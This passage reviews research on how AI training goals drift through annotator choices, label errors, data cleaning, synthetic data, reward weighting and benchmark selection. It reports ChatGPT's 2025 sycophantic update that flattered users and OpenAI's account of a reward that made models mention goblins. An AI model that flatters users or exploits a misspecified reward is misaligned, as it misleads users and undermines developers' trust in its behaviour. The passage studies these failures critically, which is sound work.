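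*Annotator Diversity in Data Practices* (Kapania, Taylor and Wang, 2023) reports on 16 interviews and a survey of 44 people who work in AI. Participants described annotator diversity in nuanced ways but rarely designed their data collection to account for it, which they attributed to operational barriers. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, the study also found that practitioners confused diversity with bias and saw it as "a source of variability to be corrected".

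Some barriers to recruiting a wider range of annotators are real. One dataset curator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) wanted annotators with varied backgrounds and beliefs, but said that asking about these might be illegal in some countries. Another had trouble finding medical experts to label radiology images, even at $75 or $100 an hour. But these barriers don't explain why a project would keep only the majority's answer, since storing each annotator's label costs almost nothing.

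### When an expert decides

Asking an expert doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, even in medicine. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months as they assessed five AI tools. Most of the managers were also practicing radiologists. The study draws on 31 evaluation meetings and 22 interviews.

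The published scores looked impressive. The brain tumor score measures how closely the tool's outlines match an expert's, and the others are AUROC or similar measures, where 1 is perfect.

| Tool | Published score | Source of the published labels | Outcome at the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.99 | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Explored further |
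| Outlines brain tumors | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, then a neuroradiologist's revisions | Explored further |
| Finds urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Explored further |
| Finds breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Unclear |
| Classifies breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies or one-year follow-up | Unclear |

When the hospital tried the tools on its own cases, all five did worse than the managers had expected. One manager called the brain tumor outlines "atrocious". To find out why, the managers compared how the tools reached a diagnosis with how they did it themselves. The ultrasound tool used only two cropped images, without the clinical information a doctor would consider. Radiologists also compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, and their profession considers it malpractice not to. But the readers in the mammogram study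 had not looked at earlier images, because the developers wanted the readers and the tool to have the same information.

Lebovitz and colleagues call an expert's conclusion "know-what" and the practices that lead to it "know-how". A label records only the conclusion, not whether the expert was confident or would normally have ordered another scan first.

The managers then began to doubt their own labels. Radiologists use several different atlases to judge bone age, and the same radiologist can give different answers at different times. Nadia, who was assessing the bone-age tool, said she had no idea how good the experts were. For brain tumors, the hospital had used a senior neuroradiologist's outlines as the standard. When the managers put one on a screen, they found patchy areas and described very different ways of drawing the edges.

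Errors in the labels limit what an accuracy score can show. Suppose a tool has to say whether each patient has a disease, and expert labels are right for 90% of patients. If the tool matches the labels for 95% of patients, it could be right for between 85% and 95%. The exact figure depends on how often the labels are wrong in the cases where the tool differs from them.

The two breast cancer tools fit this account less well, because their published labels came from biopsies or follow-up. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the readers in the mammogram study as labelers, but these readers were probably the radiologists whom the tool had outscored by 0.11. If so, the rule against looking at earlier images would have put them at a disadvantage and made the tool look better. The hospital's own trials used weaker labels, mostly one radiologist's opinion, so when a tool and a label differed, it was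 often hard to tell which was wrong.

Lebovitz and colleagues don't give the tools' scores in these trials, and a tool can do badly at a new hospital for reasons other than its labels, such as different scanners. Their study is therefore good evidence of how experts came to distrust expert labels, but weaker evidence that the labels caused the disappointing results. The managers also didn't need perfect labels to find a tool useful. The chest tool would only change the order in which doctors looked at X-rays, so the managers could accept some false alarms as long as it didn't miss urgent patients.

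### What an annotator's answer is for

Chatbot developers often can't check a rating against an independent test, the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, so they have to decide what the rating should count as. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time for. In the evidence role, they give the developers new information about the facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they represent the public and so have a say in how the chatbot should behave.

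| Role | Example question | Whom to choose | What to check | How to combine answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the developers would | Match with the developers' labels; agreement | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose of medicine correct? | People who know the subject | Agreement | Usually by majority |
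| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither agreement nor match with the developers | Share of people giving each answer |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random, representative sample | Neither agreement nor match with the developers | By a rule that is fair, often majority vote |

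The same ratings can therefore lead to different results. Suppose four out of ten annotators call a joke offensive. If their job is to extend the developers' judgment, the label is "not offensive", and the developers can overrule it whenever they disagree. If the developers want to know what a community thinks, the answer is 40%, and a majority vote would discard most of that information. If the annotators have authority, the result depends on the rule everyone accepted beforehand. Under a rule that lets a third of the annotators block an answer, the chatbot wouldn't tell the joke.

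Projects can undermine themselves by mixing the roles. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the researchers wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences", and they favored annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Both fit the extension role. But they also asked applicants how well they could recognize speech that is sensitive for different groups, which suggests that they hoped to learn from the annotators. Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement, but they did discuss hard cases with them on Slack. Coyne regards these as minor inconsistencies and accepts that the Slack channel may have been necessary.

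Vague instructions can cause a similar problem. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might judge this by company policy, another by personal opinion, and a third by guessing what most people would think. Coyne suggests this could partly explain why agreement in RLHF projects is often low. This is plausible, but Coyne doesn't test it or examine whether mixing the roles made any model worse.

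The authority role is the hardest to put into practice, because the company chooses the annotators, writes the questions and pays for the answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up agencies that operate independently of them. That works in principle, but a contractor whom the company can drop for disagreeing has little of that independence. A company that says its chatbot reflects the public's values, while removing annotators who disagree with its staff, also appears to share responsibility for decisions it still controls.

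Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality, since accuracy and tone need different annotators and checks. Developers would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward.

### When people disagree with themselves

Annotators' ratings are of little use if they would have given different ones an hour later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often the case, drawing on survey research from the 1960s onward. In an early study, Philip Converse found only a weak connection between the answers the same people gave to some political questions at different times. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind,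 so rewording the question can change the answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one chatbot answer is clearly better than another. They are more worried about questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw some of their evidence from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

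They chose these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Their estimates of how often near-identical pairs get such different scores also range from 20% in one table to 55% in another that counts many more pairs. The greeting may not matter much for alignment, since few people care which friendly greeting a chatbot uses. The role-model question is more worrying, because the person could have seen the neutral answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

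The *PluriHarms* ratings were also checked for effects of wording. Two prompts asked, in different words, for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Their average harm scores were 80 and 65, and about a quarter of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave them 100 and 0. However, the check covered only three pairs of prompts, which a single researcher had judged to have the same meaning. Across those pairs, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, so most people were fairly consistent.

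The paper's most striking figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It comes from a simulation using the *PluriHarms* ratings, which worked as follows:

1. For each annotator, the researchers measured how much the scores varied within a theme, such as privacy. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same person's scores.
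2. They split the annotators at the median of this ratio, so the filter removes half of them, not just a few unreliable people.
3. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators from the whole group, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half.
4. They used 50 out of 100 as the cutoff for a "harmful" score and took the majority's verdict.

The verdict differed from the whole group's for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The paper doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. The figure could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or both counts combined, 28 out of about 150. If it combines them, removing the less consistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts (17 of about 150).

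The simulation's definition of consistency has a bigger problem. The ratio measures how similarly a person scores different prompts on the same theme. It can't show whether people would repeat their scores, because nobody in *PluriHarms* rated the same prompt twice. Someone who gives 15 to a question about what records schools keep and 95 to a request for a particular child's address counts as less consistent than someone who scores every privacy prompt 90, although the first person may be the better judge.

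People who treat everything on a sensitive topic as harmful would have both higher scores and less variation, which could also explain why the more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues instead conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. The simulation shows that a verdict from five people can depend on which people a project keeps, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

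Their repeated ratings are more convincing, and developers could easily collect more. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators about 5% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between so they are less likely to remember their first answer. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could then compare how often annotators differ from each other with how often they differ from themselves. If Ana and Ben each change their minds about as often as they disagree, much of their disagreement may be noise. If each answers consistently and they still disagree, a majority vote would hide a real difference between them. They may have different values, or Ana may think "helpful" means informative while Ben thinks it means supportive. Repeating the items can't show which, so the developer would have to ask them.

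## Combining data and reward signals in model building

The engineers who train a model may receive the labels as a finished file, with disagreements between annotators already settled. They delete records that look wrong, reuse data from older projects, and often get another model to write examples they lack. Chatbot developers usually train the model on example answers before they use a reward model. Besides reinforcement learning, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers rejection sampling, in which developers generate several answers to each prompt and train the chatbot on the ones that score highest.

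Many of these choices are routine technical work, such as removing duplicate records, which rarely changes a model's goal. A choice changes the goal when it affects which behavior scores well or which cases count, and an engineer can easily make such a change while only meaning to clean up a file.

### Deleting the difficult cases

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) almost certainly describes the CarCorp project under different pseudonyms, since the dates and some of the interview remarks match. It adds that the data scientist, here called Max, got around the problem of the 476–525 range by deleting everyone in it from the dataset, and his model's score rose to 76%.

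According to a footnote, 76% of the people the model placed above 500 really were above it. But the company would still have had to sort the people Max had deleted. If they made up 40% of those the model placed above 500, and half of them were placed correctly, the figure would fall to about 66%. Max had replaced the question "Is this score above 500?" with one nobody had asked, "Is this score clearly high or clearly low?" He admitted that the solution was imperfect. The business team still disliked the numbers and didn't trust the model enough to test it.

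Max had nearly made a worse change earlier. He noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month, assumed they wouldn't need this kind of loan, and planned to "fix" the records as noise. Two senior colleagues stopped him, because someone with a good salary can still have debts or a past bankruptcy. He learned this only because he happened to mention the records in a meeting.

Passi and Jackson also followed a project to predict which customers of a marketing business would cancel. A business analyst had expected accuracy of 80% or 90%, but the better of two models reached about 30%. The data scientists then replaced the yes-or-no predictions with a list of customers ranked from most to least likely to cancel. Their director said this would "deemphasize the 30%".

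That sounds like spin, but the list may have been useful. The 30% meant that three in ten of the customers flagged by the model left. If one in ten customers leaves overall, calling the flagged customers reaches three times as many leavers per call as calling at random.

The analysts' reasons for trusting the model were weaker. They called the results useful within minutes, mainly because the factors the model relied on most matched their beliefs. When a factor they expected was missing from the top ten, the project manager suggested that the business might already be handling it well. He could have been right, but comparing the model with the analysts' beliefs does little to test it if matches and mismatches both count in its favor.

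The team also changed the goal when it decided which mistakes to avoid. Jasper, the marketing business's chief technology officer, first wanted a model that missed as few departing customers as possible, even if staff called many customers who were going to stay. But the data scientists tuned the model to avoid flagging customers who would stay. In the invented figures below, 500 of 2,700 customers are about to leave.

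| | Customers flagged | Leavers found | Leavers missed | Flagged customers who leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closer to what Jasper asked for | 1,500 | 475 | 25 | 32% |
| Closer to what the team built | 300 | 200 | 300 | 67% |

An engineer can produce both rows from the same model just by moving the cutoff. The warnings in the second row are right more often, but they miss most of the people Jasper wanted to reach. The data scientists thought their approach served both of his aims, finding leavers and saving staff time.

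### Data cascades

Such problems can build on each other. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 practitioners between May and July 2020. They worked in or on India (23), the United States (16), and East and West African countries (14). All worked in areas where mistakes could do serious harm, such as cancer detection, lending and road safety. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further problems later in a project. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

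| What set off the cascade | Share of practitioners | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messy physical conditions | 54.7% | Traffic cameras moved slightly, and the model stopped detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | Wildlife patrollers said a model's predicted poaching sites were wrong |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Data collectors left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
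| Poor documentation between organizations | 20.8% | A medical robotics team lost four months of data after collaborators changed its structure |

The traffic camera team still wanted to detect violations, but its model was getting worse pictures. In the poaching project, by contrast, most attacks were missing from the data. The team had trained a model to predict recorded poaching, and a test on the same records could not have shown how this differed from actual poaching. If patrollers had followed the model, they might have overpatrolled some areas while poachers moved to others. An engineer working on insurance claims had a similar problem. He estimated that 10–15% of the company's past decisions were wrong, and a model trained on them would score well for repeating the mistakes.

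Sambasivan and colleagues give several reasons why problems surfaced late. Practitioners had no standard measure of data quality, so they relied on scores for the whole system, such as accuracy. Those scores measure only how well a model fits its data, which may itself represent the world poorly. Many teams also trained on clean data collected under controlled conditions. One model for detecting eye disease, for example, worked until specks of dust appeared on the images. Problems caused by physical conditions took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after the model was in use.

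Subject experts might have noticed problems earlier, but they often had little say. Teams mostly asked them to collect data or to help once something had gone wrong. Practitioners also said that careful data work did less for their careers than building models. Still, detailed notes helped one team that collected data in a Nordic ocean, whose record of the time of a lunch break later saved a large part of the dataset.

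The percentages come from what practitioners reported in interviews about data problems, and the pandemic kept the researchers from watching anyone work. The definition also covers everything from wasted time to harm to patients. The 92% is therefore good evidence that these problems were common among the people interviewed, but it isn't a failure rate for AI projects.

### What teams don't tell each other

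Engineers can also lose sight of the goal because nobody explains it to them. For *More Engineering, No Silos*, Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organizations. Half the organizations built the model first and then planned the product around it. Twelve started with the product, and two worked on both in parallel.

Model teams often received some data and an instruction to predict something accurately. One team couldn't decide which data was relevant because it didn't know where the product would be used. Requirements rarely went beyond accuracy, security and privacy, and only two participants from model teams had received fairness requirements.

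Engineers have to decide whatever their requirements leave open. Suppose a company's Spanish-language records are messy, and nobody has told the engineers whether the product will serve Spanish speakers. Dropping those records raises accuracy and satisfies every requirement the engineers were given. The product then works badly for Spanish speakers, although no manager decided that it should.

Nahar and colleagues report fewer problems at the two organizations that worked in parallel, where data scientists helped set the product's requirements, but two are too few to prove much. The researchers also interviewed few managers and no clients, so the engineers' complaints give only one side. One participant happened on a simple test for unclear instructions when several labeling companies received the same specification and disagreed widely about the labels.

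More conversation can also add new versions of the goal. For *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, spent October to December 2023 studying a foundation's AI lab in Belgrade. The foundation trains diplomats, and its lab was building a system to summarize international conferences. Several people influenced what counted as a good summary:

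- The foundation's director wanted to automate the whole process of reporting, an idea he had developed from work that began with his 1992 master's thesis.
- A linguist taught the lab to break conversations into questions and answers.
- A debater described the answers as arguments, so the lab told the system to extract key points and supporting facts.
- The foundation's lead reporter had covered the same annual event for years and wanted to know only what was new.
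- Wu joined in too, and wrote instructions for the system based on the panel discussions Wu had attended.

All of this advice was sensible, but it described different products. A summary could include every key point and supporting fact and still contain nothing new to the reporter. To give her what she wanted, the system would have to compare each conference with earlier ones, which the lab made part of its continuing research.

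The lab also had a chatbot that answered questions by retrieving passages from conference transcripts. The lab's manager worried that it would miss the passages' context. For example, a statement by Donald Trump about a border wall might be official US policy or a personal opinion, depending on whether he was president at the time. The manager called this a performance problem, but Wu argues that it was also an ethical one because users might believe a wrong answer. The label matters because engineers usually handle performance problems themselves, whereas diplomats would have views on how much context they need.

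### Data that models write and judge

Engineers who lack data increasingly use another model to generate it. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 practitioners and 10 experts on responsible AI from 14 US organizations between May and August 2024. The practitioners used models to write training examples and test questions, simulate users, and score other models' answers. Cost was one reason, since a security expert could spend 45 minutes producing a single example for one kind of safety test.

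One practitioner wanted prompts about many social and cultural identities, to test whether a model would produce stereotypes. The responses were all about tacos, because a single example in the instructions mentioned Mexican food and overrode everything else. The practitioner found this by reading the output. Most of the others also checked their synthetic data this way, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing".

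Reading a sample works well for a fault that appears in every response, such as all of them being about tacos, but less well for rare faults. If 1% of the examples in a dataset of 100,000 are faulty, there are about 1,000 faulty examples, yet a person who reads 50 examples has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one, and must then recognize it. One practitioner said that people didn't want to do the checking "right now" because everything was so urgent.

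The automatic checks also had problems. One team accepted examples if the model that wrote them was more than 90% confident in them. Another practitioner measured diversity mainly by counting the examples that were not repeats, so a thousand different sentences about tacos would count as diverse.

A model's training can also interfere with a test. One practitioner had a model play a user trying to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes. When the chatbot refused, the simulated user congratulated it instead of trying again, so the test no longer showed how the chatbot would respond to a persistent user.

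Practitioners also worried about using the same model to produce answers and to judge them. One gave the hypothetical example that GPT-4 would probably score its own answers higher than a rival's. If that is right, engineers who use such a judge to choose training data will teach their model to write like the judge, when they only meant to select good answers.

Kapania and colleagues interviewed only people who worked in the United States, mostly with text, so the study can't show how common each practice is elsewhere. It does show why these faults are easy to miss when a model generates the data instead of a human annotator, who would probably have asked why they had to write about tacos a hundred times.

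### Adding rewards together

Chatbot developers usually want several things at once, such as answers that are both helpful and short. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so they combine the scores. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score, and the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the answer:

reward = reward model's score − *c* × length

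The number *c* sets how much quality the developers will give up for brevity. Suppose a thorough answer has 300 words and a brief one has 100.

| | Penalty per 100 words | Thorough answer | Brief answer | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reward model (scores 4 and 3) | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 | Thorough |
| Same model, higher penalty | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | Brief |
| New reward model (scores 8 and 6) | 0.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | Thorough |

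In the second row, someone has deliberately raised the penalty. In the third, the developers have only replaced the reward model. The new model still scores the thorough answer higher, but the gap between its scores is twice as large, so the same penalty counts for half as much and the chatbot learns to write longer answers. To keep the old balance, the developers would have to double *c*.

Developers can miss this because they mostly compare reward models by accuracy, meaning how often the model ranks two answers in the right order. Both reward models in the table would have the same accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better chatbots. Designing rewards by hand is also difficult. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Booth and colleagues, who found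 that practitioners struggled to do so even in a small simulated world.

The choice of prompts works like another weight. For this stage of training, *Rufus-Air* reused the prompts from HH-RLHF, the data Anthropic had collected for its helpful and harmless assistant, but used a newer reward model to score the answers instead of training on the annotators' choices. When the developers used all the prompts unfiltered, the model became noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding. They didn't intend this, but training was improving the model's scores on conversations from an older project. They caught the problem because they also tested coding separately.

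### Patches that stay

Engineers keep making such choices once people are using a model. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews from the 2021–2022 academic year with 18 machine-learning engineers who worked on products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and financial software. Most had to retrain their models regularly on new data, some every hour and others every few months. None described a scientific way of choosing the schedule, and one called it "finger to the wind".

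Retraining is slow, so engineers often fix urgent faults by adding a rule instead. One team's model kept failing to recognize the Egyptian president's name because people spell it in many ways. Correcting the training data would have taken a lot of work, so an engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. Another team's customer-service chatbot sometimes invented opening hours, so the engineers blocked any suggested reply that contained a time.

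Both rules are reasonable, but such rules accumulate. One engineer said removing them was too risky even after the model improved, because other parts of the system might fail. If the chatbot later gets access to the real opening hours, the old rule could still stop it from sharing them with customers. By then, the engineer who knew why the rule existed may have left.

Some patches change the goal on purpose. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, one company added rules to a model that allocated computing resources, so that hospitals would have enough. Engineers can explain a deliberate change like this more easily than one that nobody knows about. One engineer described code in which two variables had been swapped. The model's training accuracy was high, and a colleague noticed the error only by reading the code. Automatic alerts often didn't help either. Another engineer estimated that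 90% of them needed no immediate action, and typically ignored most of them.

The study relies on engineers' memories, and people remember strange bugs better than ordinary ones. It also can't show how often a patch changed what a product did for its users.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published in April, traces a strange habit from one reward signal to users who had nothing to do with it. According to the company, it happened as follows:

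1. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions told the chatbot to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and a reward signal in training encouraged that style.
2. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the chatbot was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. This didn't seem especially alarming at the time.
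3. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.
4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.
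5. They then tracked the words during training. As mentions increased under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them.
6. The company also found many goblins and gremlins among the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. Developers may reuse a model's own answers as examples, so a habit that earns a reward in one model can become part of the next model's lessons.

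The third step is the easiest to underestimate. Goblins were about 78 times as common per response under the Nerdy personality as elsewhere (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creatures had an advantage, not the size of that advantage. Even a small advantage can matter when training rewards it many times.

The goal changed in more than one way. With the Nerdy instructions, answers that mentioned goblins received high rewards. This was misspecification, because the developers wanted playfulness and rewarded something that often came with it. Without those instructions, the reward didn't apply, so the spread of goblins looks more like misgeneralization. But when developers use answers full of goblins as training examples, training favors goblins directly, whichever personality the user has chosen. This can happen without anyone intending it, since reusing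 a model's answers is an ordinary way to get training data.

Some outside evidence suggests that the effects of rewards can spread like this. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded an open model for traits such as truthfulness in one set of scenarios, and its behavior also improved in areas they had left out of training. The effect was much weaker in other models, so developers can't assume that a reward's effects will or won't spread.

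OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The filtering took some judgment because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex to suppress the goblin mentions, the same kind of patch that the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study described.

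Users and staff were the first to notice the habit, and OpenAI says no falling test score or sudden change in a training measure pointed to it. This isn't surprising, because nobody had a reason to test for goblins, and the reward signal gave them higher scores.

This is OpenAI's own account of a fairly harmless and funny mistake, and outsiders can't check it. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, which would be the best test of the cause. The fall in mentions after March is weaker evidence, because the company also withdrew the instructions that asked for playful language. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether people, a rubric or another model produced the reward scores. Still, the reward is a convincing explanation for the first part of the story, because the habit was heavily concentrated in one personality and the reward favored it in most of the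 datasets.

The investigation was also easier than most would be, because staff could count a particular word. They could not have found the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 sycophantic update by searching for a single word.

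## Choosing metrics and deciding on release

In April 2025, a ChatGPT update that flattered users did well on most of OpenAI's tests, but the company had to withdraw it within days. Developers choose what to test, what counts as a good result, and what to do when results conflict. If a team keeps picking whichever version scores best, the score becomes the team's goal, even if someone chose it only because it was convenient.

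### Tests before a release

A large developer may use all five kinds of test in the table. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company used most of them at the time of the update.

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benchmarks | Scores on questions that anyone can use | How people will use this particular product |
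| Internal test sets | Scores on the company's own questions, on anything from coding to personality | Problems nobody wrote questions about |
| Safety tests | Dangerous answers, especially to people who want to do harm | Harm that builds up over ordinary conversations |
| Expert trials | The impressions of experienced staff who spend time with the model | Problems that only other kinds of users would notice |
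| A/B tests | Ratings and behavior of a small group who get the new model, compared with users who keep the old one | Harms that users enjoy, or that affect very few of them |

Managers then have to weigh the results. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a model can get better at ten things and become dangerous in one. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on testing digital products, recommends giving each test a clear role in the decision. Some tests only help developers find and fix weaknesses. Others are guardrails, where a bad enough result stops the launch even if average quality has improved. In April 2025, OpenAI used its main safety tests as guardrails and its tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception mostly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy.

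Smaller teams may have no such routine. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026) draws on interviews with eight engineers who build AI-powered applications. Those without a machine learning background often tried a prototype by hand, released it, and waited for user feedback to find out whether it was any good.

### How benchmarks became a competition

Shared benchmarks made it easier to compare methods that had been tested on different data. In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were trying to get computers to read handwriting, and each tested its methods on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then tried the different methods on the same 1,800 characters. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% got only 19.6% right. As Orr and Kang recount in *AI as a Sport* (2024), one of the two, Highleyman,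 mailed copies of the data to anyone who asked. Researchers adopted it despite his warning that it was incomplete and would do only as a temporary standard.

In 1986 the American defense research agency DARPA returned to funding AI after a decade of distrust, this time setting fixed tasks and having a separate government agency score the results. Funders no longer had to take researchers' word for their progress. Researchers could quickly see whether a change had helped, and some began testing their systems every hour. Frequent testing is a good way to improve a system as long as the score measures the right thing.

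The Netflix Prize shows that a system can meet its target score and still not be released. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a system that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. About 40,000 teams formed, and the winning system combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Customers had also started streaming films during the contest, which let Netflix see what they actually watched, so it cared less about predicting ratings.

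The contestants had to work toward the score, but Netflix could still ask whether the winning system was worth having. This is harder when the people who judge a model also need a high score to advertise it. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement, so readers often had no rival's score to compare.

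A company can give a misleading impression this way without faking anything. If a new model is no better than the old one, and its scores on 20 benchmarks rise or fall by chance, about ten will rise, and the company can list only those ten in its announcement. There are also innocent reasons for the variety. Developers need harder tests once models do well on the old ones, and a coding model needs different tests from an image generator. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, so the companies may have published fuller results in their technical documents.

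Some cases are more troubling. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. It also criticizes OpenAI for funding FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, while the two companies involved kept the partnership secret and agreed only verbally that OpenAI wouldn't train on it. This doesn't show that OpenAI did train on it, but outsiders had no way to tell.

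### What people do with benchmark scores

Inside companies, benchmark scores seem to matter less than the announcements suggest. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, all of whom had used benchmarks or decided against them. For academic researchers, beating the previous best score could be enough to show that a method worked, and one said that a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People who worked on products or policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, which they couldn't learn from a comparison with other models. A software developer said he had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

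Low scores had more influence than high ones. A drop could lead engineers to look for a mistake, and one participant called a very bad score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. This is reasonable, because a medical chatbot that gets simple questions about doses wrong is probably not ready, while one that gets them all right might still fail to ask a patient about other medicines.

But a benchmark that only rules models out can still affect what a company releases. Suppose a team makes 40 versions of a model and drops the 35 with the lowest scores. It may then choose among the remaining five by talking to them, and truthfully say that a benchmark wasn't its reason for launching. If the best version for users was among the 35, the team dropped it without trying it.

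Benchmarks were most useful to people whose metric closely matched their goal. People working on speech recognition were fairly happy with word error rate, which counts the words a system gets wrong. Finding a metric that closely matches good advice is much harder.

### Safety benchmarks that companies don't use

Public benchmarks seem to matter most for safety, because outsiders could use them to hold developers to account. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and who often didn't know whether anyone used their work. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether other developers had adopted it.

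Those who worked in industry said their companies needed safety evaluations to make real decisions but didn't use published benchmarks for this. The companies used internal tests, records of how people used the product, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One reason to prefer private tests is that published questions can end up in a model's training data. One developer thought a question was valid only until he shared it, so he estimated an expiration date for each dataset he published.

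He was also the only one of the five who regularly updated his benchmark. The others mentioned the cost and the lack of any sign that people were using their benchmarks. This could easily become a cycle, since companies have one more reason to ignore a benchmark that is outdated.

The developers disagreed about what it means when raters can't agree on whether an answer is safe. Two treated low agreement as a defect. One of them, who worked on mental health, held training sessions and several rounds of annotation because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Another developer saw disagreement as inherent to the subject, since people in different parts of the world have different stereotypes. This developer thought a benchmark should cover the range of views.

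As with training labels, either view can be right, depending on the question. The choice also affects what a benchmark score means. If a developer removes every question that raters disagree about, a model can score 99% on the clear cases that remain while nobody knows how it handles the contested ones.

Five interviews can't show how common this is, and Li and colleagues recruited participants mainly through their own professional networks and social media. Still, even these participants, who build safety benchmarks for a living, don't rely on published ones at work. A larger group of benchmark users had earlier described something similar to Hardy and colleagues.

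### Settling for a metric

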